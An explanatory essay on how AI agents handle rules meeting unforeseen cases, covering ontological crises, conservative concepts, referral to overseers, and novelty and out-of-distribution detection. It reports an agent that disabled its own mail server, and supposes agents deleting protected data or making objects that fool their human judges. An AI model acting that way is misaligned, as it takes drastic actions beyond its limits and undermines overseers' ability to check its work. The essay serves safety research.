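# Narrow concepts and asking humans when an AI's constraint meets an unforeseen case

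## What happens when a rule meets a case its authors did not foresee

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving files. The people who deploy agents usually give them prohibitions along with the task, such as not to spend above a certain sum, write to customers or touch the backups. Nearly all such prohibitions rest on ordinary human concepts, which people apply easily to familiar cases. They become hard to apply when the agent meets a case that the people who wrote the rule never considered, and that the concept might or might not cover. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have proposed agents that do not settle such cases by guessing. Such an agent might keep to a narrow range of actions, look for a plan that is acceptable on every plausible reading of the rule, report that the case is unclear, or stop and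 ask a human. All of these approaches either leave useful work undone or take up people's time.

### A trained network and a rule about customer records

Suppose a company has an agent maintain its servers under one firm rule, never to destroy customer records. For months the rule is easy to follow, and the agent deletes temporary files but keeps the customer database, its backups and the scanned contracts. Then a disk runs nearly full. Its largest file is a neural network that a data team trained two years ago on support tickets and purchase histories, which the team has since deleted. The network can still reproduce some of what customers wrote, with errors, but nobody can search it like a table. It is unclear whether deleting the network would destroy customer records.

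One can argue for either of two readings of "record." The network contains no records if the word means entries that somebody filed and can look up, but it is the last record left if the word covers anything that preserves the information. The people who wrote the rule had tables in mind and never chose between these readings.

The rule is a *constraint*, which means it forbids certain actions or outcomes whatever they would achieve, so the agent may not break it even when the disk is full. The agent's *permitted set* is the actions and outcomes it treats as allowed without asking, such as deleting temporary files. The network is a *novel case*, one that differs from every labelled example in a way that may matter to the constraint. The definition includes that last condition because every file is new in some respect, such as its name or date, and an agent that took all such differences seriously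 would never delete anything.

The agent can extrapolate by applying the learned concept to the novel case as best it can, and a sensible agent would weigh the stakes as it did so. If losing records would cost the company $1,000,000 and keeping a useless file costs $500, deletion has the lower expected cost whenever the probability that the network counts as a customer record is below 0.0005. But the decision then depends on the number that the agent has least reason to trust. The agent learned the concept from tables and temporary files, and those examples contain almost no information about whether the probability for a neural network is closer to 0.01, which would rule out deletion, or 0.0001, which would allow it.

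The agent can also treat the case as forbidden and leave the file alone. This protects the network, but is over-cautious if the company would have been glad to lose the file. Leaving the file can also cause harm, because the database may fail to save new orders once the disk is full.

Alternatively, the agent can make a *referral*, which means stopping before it acts and putting the case to its *overseer*, a human or trusted stand-in. A referral takes somebody's time and delays the work, and its value depends on whether the overseer understands what the file is.

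Finally, the agent can choose a plan that avoids the unclear case, such as compressing old logs to free disk space. Nobody then has to decide what counts as a customer record until there are no more old logs to compress.

Agents now in use do not reliably ask a human before taking drastic action. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent disabled its own mail server to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, which would have been far less disruptive. The case is not an exact match for the customer-records case, since the researchers blame the agent's poor grasp of consequences more than any doubt about what "secret" meant. Disabling the server also left the owner without mail.

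### Unfamiliar things and changed categories

Some novel cases are odd items that the agent can describe in terms it already has. If a customer's order is scribbled on a napkin and photographed, the agent knows what photographs, orders and customers are, and only the combination is new. A more fundamental kind of novelty is an *ontological shift*, in which the categories the agent uses to describe the world change, and the old concept no longer clearly applies even to things it used to cover. For example, an agent might start with a model in which a disk contains files, and each file either holds customer records or does not. Later it adopts a more accurate model, in which the disk contains small blocks of data that many files share. No block is a customer record, and deleting one may damage forty files slightly. The rule is the same, but the agent's description of the world no longer contains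 the objects the rule refers to.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this problem for goals. His agent has a utility function, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The possible states come from the agent's current model of the world, or ontology. In one of his examples, an agent with a classical physics model must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may not refer to anything in the new model.

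De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one and $U$ the utility function on $O_0$. If a map $\phi$ takes each state of $O_1$ to a probability distribution over states of $O_0$, the agent can value a new state by translating it with $\phi$ and applying $U$. To find $\phi$, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction and tunes the two together so that either model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, the result should be close to a direct prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should also match.

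De Blanc tested his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four locations, wants to stand at the right end, and then discovers that there are five. The best result of ten runs matched the ends of the long corridor with the ends of the short one, so the agent still goes to the right end. The map assigned the new middle location to the second old location with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. This split doesn't affect the agent's goal, because neither old location had any value. But if the agent had been forbidden to stand on the second location, the translated rule would make the new middle location about half forbidden, which doesn't settle whether the agent may stand there. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc, and it becomes intractable for large models. It also uses only the predictive structure of the two models, so the reason somebody wanted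 the rule has no effect on the translation.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a different failure. Programmers train a system to produce diamond, labeling outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a nuclear model of physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its tool for finding atoms finds none, so it becomes indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the same goal in *Ontology identification problem*, an explanatory article published on the website Arbital. He chose diamond because its definition seems crisp. The term "customer record" is vaguer than "diamond" even before the system's model changes.

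If a prohibition relies on a concept that matches nothing in the agent's new model, it forbids nothing, and the agent carries on as though it were free to do anything. If the agent instead works from a set of permitted actions, and the concept of what is permitted stops matching anything, the agent halts. Halting may be expensive, but people will notice it.

### Why more labelled examples do not settle the matter

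Even many examples might not be enough to teach a system the intended concept, as a well-known machine learning parable illustrates. In Soares's version, researchers wanted a classifier to pick out photographs of woods with a tank concealed among the trees. They photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the woods with tanks on the next day, which was cloudy. The classifier did extremely well, even on photographs the researchers had held back from training, but it did poorly on new ones because it had learned to recognise brightness.

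The reasoning behind the parable is easy to make exact. Two properties, tank or no tank and cloudy or sunny, give four combinations, and the training photographs cover only two of them. The labels of the other two are free, so four concepts fit the data perfectly:

| Concept | Tank, cloudy (seen) | No tank, sunny (seen) | Tank, sunny (never seen) | No tank, cloudy (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
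| Tank | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cloudy | yes | no | no | yes |
| Tank and cloudy | yes | no | no | no |
| Tank or cloudy | yes | no | yes | yes |

A thousand more photographs from the same two days would not rule out any of the four concepts. When $k$ yes-or-no properties always go together in the data, $2^{2^k-2}$ concepts fit, which is 64 for three properties and more than a billion for five. The learner has to choose among them by some preference of its own, usually for simplicity, and brightness is a simpler property than the presence of a tank.

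The customer-records rule has the same gap. Every labelled record had been filed by somebody, was searchable, and could be used to recover the information; the temporary files had none of these properties. Ten thousand more tables would not reduce the network's uncertainty. One label on an item that preserves information without being searchable would help a great deal, but to collect it somebody must first suspect that such an item could exist. Soares makes the same point about human values in general, that a training set may cover every dimension its makers can think of and still miss some that matter.

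Statistical correction does not solve the problem either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a standard technique for a model trained on one distribution of inputs, $p_0$, and used on another, $p^*$. The technique weights each training example $x$ by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. The estimates become highly unstable unless the two distributions are close, and a kind of input that never occurred in training has no examples to reweight. The technique also assumes that the right label for a given input stays the same. Nobody can test this without labels from the new conditions, so the system may fail unnoticed.

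The tank story is almost certainly false. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that contradict one another (in one the classifier relies on the angle of shadows, in another on how the film was developed) and traces them to a probable origin in a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Soares cites a 1992 paper by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, which already introduces the story as a "legend", according to the discussion thread *machine learning and unintended consequences*. The table above is arithmetic and does not depend on the story. The essay argues that real systems do sometimes learn the wrong property, but that the story exaggerates the problem. A better-attested case, though still only an anecdote, comes from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who recalled that his laboratory once prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days,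 and a classifier told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

### Where the proposals came from

The idea that a system should find such gaps and ask about them was developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor of the institute where de Blanc wrote. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed "ambiguity identification" among their open problems. Given training data and a model of the world, a system would have to find the dimensions that the data neglect. It would then generate queries that resemble its earlier examples but differ along a neglected dimension. Soares pointed out that nearly every dimension is neglected. A system might spend its first two weeks asking whether wind patterns and differences in elevation matter, and the programmers might lose interest before it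 asked whether happy-looking human shapes need brains.

Yudkowsky distinguished this problem from that of locating a concept's boundary, for which computer scientists already had methods that ask about borderline items. In Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, he imagines such a method applied to the tank photographs, this time with the tanks in the sunny ones. The system has learned to look for brightness, so it shows the user random patterns of pixels at middling light levels. The baffled user correctly answers "not tanks" each time, but the system still relies on brightness and concludes only that tanks require very bright light. Yudkowsky wanted a system that notices when the user could have meant more than one thing and asks which. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, he also proposed that an agent learn a conservative concept, a fairly simple one that fits the labelled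 examples and classifies as little else as possible as positive.

Two research agendas brought the problem to a wider audience in 2016. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues saw the technical challenge as the one Amodei and colleagues called robustness to distributional change, but they set a more demanding standard. They wanted guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". A method that was right 95% of the time was not enough, because even one error could be unacceptable. This led them to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner must be accurate whenever it answers and may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. Amodei and colleagues stayed closer to the machine learning of the time. Their example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors that is moved to an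 office and tries to wash the pets with soap. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a 2025 survey, pairs specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety problems, so that methods developed for one can be applied to the other.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's page objected that the main question is whether a system is motivated to check, not whether it can notice ambiguity, since a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two rival classifications. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", cannot rely on that knowledge in its earlier inferences. The objection looks stronger now that language models can discuss the possible meanings of an instruction, and the mail-server incident fits it fairly well. The reply still has some force for whatever the system learned first, because its later guesses about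 people depend on it.

Even an agent that notices the ambiguity and is willing to ask a human may be unable to. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that it can be unclear what to ask, that there may be no time to ask in urgent situations, and that the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. If the server's disk will be full in ten minutes and the overseer is asleep, the agent has to fall back on actions it is allowed to take without an answer.

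## Drawing the permitted set narrowly

An agent that cannot wait for an answer must rely on its permitted set, so the breadth of that set matters a great deal. Yudkowsky's conservative concept, which has to be both simple and small, is one way to limit it. These two requirements conflict because the simplest concept that fits some examples is often very broad, and the smallest is just a list of the examples.

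### Neither the simplest concept nor the smallest

Suppose somebody has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Arbital's page on conservative concepts gives four concepts that fit these answers:

| Concept | Members from 1 to 100 | Includes 7? | Includes 9? | Includes 21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
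| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest concept, but it also covers −1 and $9^{999}$, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. The bare list avoids this but excludes any fifth number. Yudkowsky counts the two middle concepts as simple and conservative, with the primes slightly more complicated and slightly narrower.

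Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) lists problems in building an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. In a comment on it, Emma Borhanian asked whether a bare list of four numbers is more complex than "primes from 3 to 19". She thought a learner would need more numbers before the definition of a prime was worth including. For four numbers she is probably right. Each number below 32 takes five binary digits, so the list takes twenty. The two endpoints already use ten, leaving only ten to define "prime". But the list gets longer with every example while the definition stays the same length, so which concept is simpler depends on how many examples the learner has seen.

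Yudkowsky's more practical example is an agent that must make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. The simplest boundary might admit anything that looks right and consists mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, including a burrito containing botulinum toxin. The programmers could add a burrito with botulinum as a negative example, but the agent might then learn to avoid only botulinum, and they would need more examples for ricin and radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hoped that positive examples could replace some of these negative ones. None of the five burritos was poisonous, so a concept that stays close to them excludes poisons that nobody thought to list. The concept must still allow a sixth burrito that isn't a molecular copy of an earlier one. It must also apply to burritos rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look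 identical to a camera.

Taylor and colleagues imagine an agent that has seen detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other things. If it learns the simplest concept of a screwdriver, it may make extremely tiny ones because they are cheaper. If it learns the smallest concept, only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers count, and because the agent can't copy any of them as precisely as the scans record them, it may report that it can't make a screwdriver. The first failure occurs because the simplest concept leaves out size. Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's explanation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values.

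### Which concept to draw narrowly

In these examples the agent is supposed to produce what the concept describes, so a narrow concept limits what it may do. If the concept describes something prohibited, a narrow concept can allow the agent to do more.

Suppose the company shows its server agent the customer database, the backups and the scanned contracts as examples of "customer record", and the agent learns a conservative concept from them, perhaps "entries that somebody filed and can look up." The trained network falls outside this concept, so the rule against destroying customer records does not protect it. If the agent instead learns a conservative concept of "may be deleted" from the temporary files, the network falls outside that concept too, and the agent leaves it alone.

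The agent is equally reluctant to say yes in both cases, but in the first case a "no" allows the deletion. If $P$ is the permitted set and $F$ is everything else, then making $P$ as small as the evidence allows also makes $F$ as large as it allows. A designer who starts from a prohibition therefore needs either a broad concept of what is forbidden or a narrow concept of what is permitted.

The same word may even need a narrow concept under one rule and a broad one under another. Suppose another rule lets the agent send customer records, and nothing else, to the company's auditor. A narrow concept of "customer record" is cautious here, because the agent then sends only the obvious tables, whereas the rule against destruction calls for a broad one. An agent that uses the same boundary for both rules will be careless about one of them. It could instead leave the network unclassified and, under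 each rule, treat it in whichever way does not permit the action.

### Ways to draw the boundary

A reader of Arbital's page asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that avoids false positives while remaining simple. A comment there proposes a loss, meaning a quantity for the learner to minimise, that expresses this idea:

$$L = 100(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FP} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FN} + \lambda R$$

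FP is the rate at which the classifier accepts negative examples, FN is the rate at which it rejects positive ones, $R$ measures its complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how much complexity matters. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier should avoid false positives, so the description is empty without an account of how. If the examples are ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, the agent lacks the information to work out what people meant and has to stay very close to the positive examples.

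The number example supports him, at least if the learner measures both error rates on its labelled examples. "All odd numbers" gets all seven labels right, so FP and FN are both zero, and multiplying them by 100 or even a million changes nothing. Only $\lambda R$ remains, and it is lowest for the simplest concept, so the learner would choose "all odd numbers". A hard constraint has the same problem. Bshouty and Burroughs (2005), in *Maximizing Agreements with One-Sided Error with Applications to Heuristic Learning*, study learners that must agree with every negative example and then with as many positive ones as possible, but this doesn't narrow the concept when there are no negative examples. The comment that proposed the loss suggested that any real difference would have to come from detecting ambiguity.

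One-class classification fills this gap by making the learner pay for the space its concept takes up. According to Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, a good description of a set of examples covers all of them and "includes no superfluous space." Their method draws a sphere around the examples, can bend the boundary into other shapes, and uses negative examples, where there are any, to tighten it. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, look for the smallest region that contains at least a share $\beta$ of the probability:

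$$S_\beta = \arg\min_S \{\mathrm{vol}(S) : P(S) \ge \beta\}$$

One of their approaches turns this into a two-class problem by generating artificial negative points. If the points are spread evenly over the whole space, the share that falls inside a boundary estimates its volume, so the false-positive term in the loss above can be computed by counting them. But volume depends on the scale of measurement, so switching from days to the logarithm of days for a file's age can change which region is smallest.

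Another approach uses the version space, the set of hypotheses that still agree with every label. A textbook section, *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, orders hypotheses from specific to general, and a cautious agent can adopt the most specific one that fits. Suppose the server agent measures how long ago anybody opened a file and how much of its content the company could rebuild from other files:

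| File | Days since last opened | Share that could be rebuilt | Overseer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program cache | 40 | 100% | may delete |
| Old installer | 90 | 97% | may delete |
| Temporary export | 200 | 99% | may delete |
| Duplicate log | 365 | 98% | may delete |
| Customer database | 0 | 5% | keep |
| Scanned contracts | 20 | 10% | keep |
| Trained network | 300 | 0% | none yet |

The rule "delete anything unopened for more than 20 days" is very simple and fits all six answers, but it permits deleting the network. The tightest rectangle around the four approved files runs from 40 to 365 days and from 97% to 100%, so it excludes the network. It also excludes a program cache last opened 30 days ago, which the overseer would probably be glad to have deleted.

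Lecture notes by Abernethy and Miao (2015), *Risk and PAC-Learnable Class*, give a bound on such errors. If the true permitted set is a rectangle, then the tightest rectangle around the approved examples lies inside it, and all of the agent's errors are refusals of things that were allowed. To bound how often these happen, draw a strip along each of the four inner edges of the true rectangle, each wide enough to contain a new file with probability $\varepsilon/4$. If the examples include at least one file in every strip, the learned rectangle reaches into all four, and the area it misses has a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that $n$ independent examples leave some strip empty is at most

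$$4\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^n \le 4e^{-\varepsilon n/4}$$

which is no more than $\delta$ when $n \ge \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$. With 480 labelled files, the agent can be 99% sure of wrongly refusing at most 5% of future files, as long as these come from the same source.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, had already proved one-sided guarantees of this type for several classes of logical rules. With probability at least $1-1/h$, where $h$ is a number the user chooses, his learner produces a program that never accepts a negative case and misses at most a share $1/h$ of the positive ones. For rules made of conditions that must all hold, each with a limited number of alternatives, the learner needs only positive examples. The limit on missed cases applies when cases turn up as often as they did in training, while the guarantee against wrongly accepting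 a case covers every possible input. This strongly favours narrow concepts, because an agent facing a novel case can't rely on the frequencies it saw in training.

But the promise holds only if the true concept is among the hypotheses the learner considers, a condition called realizability. Suppose that because of a lawsuit, the company must keep every file last opened between 120 and 150 days ago. The permitted set now has a gap, which no rectangle can represent. The approved files lie on both sides of the gap, so the tightest rectangle around them covers it. The agent also has to measure the right things. If it recorded only the number of days, the tightest interval would run from 40 to 365 and include the network. The labels must be correct too, because a single incorrect example removes the true concept from the version space, as the lecture notes *Concept Learning* point out. If the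 overseer approves one file by mistake, the tightest rectangle stretches to include it.

Taylor and colleagues suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive instances. In a version space, these are the cases that every remaining hypothesis accepts. *Concept Learning* similarly notes that a partly learned concept is still useful wherever all the hypotheses agree. For rectangles this gives the tightest rectangle again, since every rectangle that fits the approved files contains it. But in the number example, the four concepts in the table agree only on 3, 5, 13 and 19. If the bare list is one of the hypotheses, the agent can never accept anything new. The designer therefore has to exclude such lists in advance, which again means requiring the concept to be simple.

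### Unusual steps in a plan

A narrow concept of the goal doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it. Yudkowsky therefore also proposed conservative planning, in which the agent prefers plans that resemble ones people have approved before, or the ways such things usually happen. An agent asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a nanomachine to assemble the burrito. In a computer game where it had only seen human players walk, it would carry a box across the room on foot even if it could fly.

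In Yudkowsky's example of smiling faces, an agent that learns the simplest concept of a smile might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces. With a conservative concept, it might pursue only smiles on people who are feeling pleasure, and a conservative planner might produce these with existing drugs, such as heroin, instead of inventing new ones. A plan made entirely of familiar steps can still be terrible, and Yudkowsky presents this outcome as closer to what people wanted but not as a solution.

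The agent can either look for plans with few or no unusual steps, or choose a plan on other grounds and flag the unusual steps for the user to check. Flagging keeps good but unfamiliar plans available. If building the burrito with a nanomachine had the fewest side effects, the agent could propose it and wait for the user's decision. Yudkowsky also wanted an agent to ask before developing any new technology or taking control of new resources.

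Flagging only works if the agent can recognise unusual steps, which is what novelty detectors are for, and also considers steps in combination. Suppose the server agent often moves files into the temporary folder and empties that folder every night. If it moves the customer database there to make room, each step is routine, but the database is deleted that night. So the agent also has to compare the outcome of the whole plan with earlier outcomes.

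### Whether ordinary learning would be enough

In a comment on Yudkowsky's proposals, Christiano (2016) suggested a more direct method. The agent would keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means, and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing. If it gave two readings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an extreme example of the first might fit only that reading and so have a 0.6 chance of being a burrito, while an ordinary burrito that fits both would have a probability of 1.

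Yudkowsky was not convinced that this would always give conservative results. If the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones are fresh, the agent might keep removing traces of staleness until the result was unlike any burrito it had seen. A hypothesis that burritos can be too fresh would prevent this, but nobody can be sure that the agent has one. The agent might also learn to model the people who label burritos, then make a strange object whose appearance makes them completely certain that it is a burrito. He accepted that Christiano's method might amount to conservatism if the agent had enough hypotheses, but thought that building conservatism in directly might be easier for systems not far beyond human ability.

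Three days later Christiano distinguished two hopes a designer might have. The first is that the agent will extend the concept to new cases as people intended, which he felt hopeless about. The second is only that the agent will avoid mistakes, where a burrito is defined as whatever some actual judge would accept given enough time. Christiano argued that this second hope requires no special work on conservative concepts. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an agent trained on the judge's verdicts can learn it and earn high reward by making only definite burritos.

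Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the agent could not tamper with and that could detect poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano replied that the key question was how powerful the judge must be. He thought, but was not certain, that it needed to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If it examined 1% of the burritos, it could use fifty times the maker's resources on each and still use only half the maker's total. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a way for the judge to win.

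Christiano's argument seems strong where such a judge exists and a mistake during training does little harm. The company could probably assemble a panel that would settle the status of any file, given enough time. But if the panel examines 1% of deletions after they happen, it cannot bring back a network it would have wanted to keep. So the agent would have to learn the concept before it got access to the disk, from training that included files that raise the same question as the network.

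### Searching inside the boundary

An agent that searches hard for the best option can find bad cases even inside a narrow boundary. Suppose one in a thousand of its permitted options is unacceptable. If it picks at random, it chooses an unacceptable option 0.1% of the time. But if the unacceptable options also score best on whatever the agent is trying to maximise, and it takes the best of 1,000 random options, it chooses an unacceptable one about 63% of the time. With 10,000 options, it almost always does. In the lawsuit example, the files that the company has to keep might be large archives that fall inside the agent's rectangle. An agent trying to free the most space with the fewest deletions would delete them first.

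Yudkowsky expected this problem to be worst for very powerful optimisers, and thought that even a fairly simple conservative concept might contain some dangerous instances. He suggested two additional safeguards. One is to have users check the flagged steps and results before the agent acts, which depends on users being able to judge them. The other is to treat a case as exceptional if it is the only one inside the boundary with a special property the agent is looking for. An agent that needs 200 GB would then treat the only permitted file of that size as exceptional. Yudkowsky noted a difficulty with this definition, which is that every planned event is special because the agent planned it.

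Taylor and colleagues described the same problem in the machine learning of 2016. A system that trains a classifier and then produces whatever the classifier accepts most confidently tends to find adversarial examples, which are odd inputs that the classifier gets badly wrong. Training on these with correct labels helps only partly, because people may find them hard to label and other adversarial examples will remain. Generative adversarial modelling instead trains one system to make objects that another cannot distinguish from real examples, so it favours typical objects over extreme ones. This standard may be too strict, because a system can often detect differences it cannot remove. For example, if the agent lacks the exact shade of paint used on the original screwdrivers, all of its screwdrivers will look fake.

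They were also unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, a real category rather than a name for whatever matches people's intuitions about caution. The examples above give some reason for doubt. Two different concepts count as conservative for the same seven numbers, and a sphere around the approved files would differ from the rectangle. All of these methods trade simplicity against size, and the definition doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

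Probability theory offers one possible rate. If the four positive numbers were drawn at random from a concept with $m$ members, the chance of drawing exactly those numbers in that order is $(1/m)^4$. They are then about 2.7 times as probable under "primes from 3 to 19", which has seven members, as under "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which has nine. They are about nine times as probable under the bare list as under the primes, so the learner will prefer the primes only if it considered them more than nine times as plausible as the list beforehand. This calculation holds only if the examples are drawn at random from the whole concept. An overseer who labels whatever files happen to come up isn't sampling at random, and an allowed type of file may be missing only because nobody has needed to delete one yet.

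## Recognising that a case is unfamiliar

The server agent left the trained network alone because one of its two measurements, the share of a file that the company could rebuild, put the network far from every approved file. Real agents may describe a file with thousands of features, so they need a novelty detector, which scores how unusual a case is. When the score passes a threshold, the agent stops treating the case as routine. A detector can raise a false alarm about an ordinary case or miss a new one. Designers have plenty of ordinary cases for measuring false alarms, but no representative sample of unforeseen cases for measuring misses.

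### Distance and density

The simplest score is the distance from the new case to the nearest labelled one. Suppose the server agent divides the days since a file was last opened by 365, so that both measurements run from 0 to 1. Among the six labelled files, the largest distance to a nearest neighbour is 0.45. The network is 0.77 from its nearest neighbour, the scanned contracts, so a threshold of 0.5 flags it as unfamiliar. But if the agent leaves the first measurement in days, the network's nearest neighbour is the duplicate log, about 65 units away, while the log is 165 units from its own nearest neighbour. The network then looks more familiar than the log, which the overseer has already approved. Adding many irrelevant features also distorts the score, because differences in those features outweigh differences in the few that matter.

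Density estimation fits a probability distribution to past cases and treats a new case as novel if its density is low. It works better than a single distance cutoff when some kinds of file are tightly clustered and others are spread out. A low density may only mean that a case is rare, like an export the company makes once a year. An unfamiliar case can also have a high density. If the agent uses 1,000 independent features, each following a standard bell curve, nearly all files lie about 32 units from the average file, since $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. A file that is exactly average in every feature has the highest density, so it passes any density threshold that ordinary files pass, even though the agent has never seen anything like it.

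Both methods usually score cases one at a time, so they can miss cases that are suspicious only as a group. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019. The system might score each COVID patient's scan as normal, but a dense cluster of similar scans would suggest that something had changed.

### Disagreement between trained models

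Another option is to train several models on the same labels and flag any case on which they disagree. An agent with ten classifiers might delete a file only if at least nine of them classify the deletion as allowed. But the models may all make the same mistake. Ten copies of the tank classifier, started from different random settings, could all learn to detect brightness. They would then all classify an empty wood on a cloudy day as containing a tank.

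A designer can reduce this risk by searching for models that fit the labels but disagree about new cases, an idea related to the version-space methods in the next section. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, apply it to an agent that imitates an expert over many steps. The agent has demonstrations from one environment. From a second environment, it has recordings of the situations the expert met, without the expert's actions. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits the demonstrations, along with a few "validators", other policies that fit them equally well. The agent follows its policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops.

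A few validators are enough, by symmetry. If $K$ validators and one extra policy come from the same distribution, the extra policy is equally likely to be any of the $K+1$, so the chance that it departs from the agent's policy strictly before every validator does is at most $1/(K+1)$, or 1% with 99 validators. A result from game theory gives a way to draw validators that works for every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's. If the total loss over a run stays bounded, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the number of steps, whereas checking each step separately would need a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the number of steps.

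The basic guarantee requires the expert's policy to be among those the agent considers, although it weakens gradually when this is only approximately true. It also covers only harm that occurs before the agent stops. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database could satisfy the guarantee and still leave the database broken.

### Conformal prediction

None of these scores has an obvious threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from past cases and gives a guarantee about how often the result will be right. Suppose the overseer has labelled 99 files that the agent's classifier did not train on. For each file, the agent computes one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the overseer's answer, so a high score means a surprising answer. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.70. For a new file, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most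 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

| New file | "May delete" | "Keep" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program cache | 0.95 | 0.05 | may delete |
| Signed contract | 0.10 | 0.90 | keep |
| Trained network, classifier unsure | 0.55 | 0.45 | both answers |
| Trained network, classifier confident | 0.97 | 0.03 | may delete |

The agent acts alone only when the set contains a single answer. With $n$ past cases and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the set $C(X)$ for a new case $X$ contains the right answer $Y$ with probability

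$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If they are, the new file's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof does not require a good classifier, but a poor one will produce many sets that contain both answers.

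A novel case breaks the assumption, because it comes from a different source than past cases. In the last row of the table, a classifier that is confidently wrong about the network gives a set with one answer, and the agent deletes the network. The guarantee is also an average over all files. Even if the files are exchangeable, the sets could be wrong for every neural network as long as neural networks make up less than a tenth of the files.

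The same ranking argument can set a threshold for a novelty score such as distance. The agent might set aside 99 ordinary files and flag a new file when at most four of them score at least as high. An ordinary file then has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. This bound requires only that the ordinary files be exchangeable with one another, so it still holds when novel cases appear. It does not limit how often the agent misses a novel case.

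### When detection is possible

Limiting how many unfamiliar cases a detector misses requires some assumption about what those cases can be like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, shows when such assumptions are enough. The learner trains only on familiar cases and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions the designer allows, the same algorithm's expected error approaches the best its class of rules can achieve as examples accumulate.

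If the designer allows for every pair, detection is not learnable with any class of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging, because familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. Suppose some networks that preserve customer data have exactly the same measurements as some temporary files. Whether the agent should flag files with those measurements depends on how common the networks are, which it can't learn from training data that contain no networks.

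Ruling out overlap does not always help. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class can fit. It applies if some rule in the class accepts infinitely many cases as familiar and every case would be flagged as unfamiliar by at least one rule. Many neural networks meet these conditions. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension means that enough examples will identify a good rule, but here the examples do not determine where the unfamiliar cases begin.

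Fang and colleagues' positive results need stronger conditions. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the measurements are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. This condition requires that, for each familiar distribution, a single rule be close to the best available both on familiar cases and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. They concluded that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

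Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition so that the number of examples needed could depend on the distributions. Non-overlap alone was still not enough, but detection became learnable if every novel case lay more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one. The agent can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a case it has seen. By assumption, no novel case is that close, so the agent never accepts one. As examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all familiar cases. Detection is also learnable if the familiar and novel cases don't overlap and at least one of the two distributions has a smooth density.

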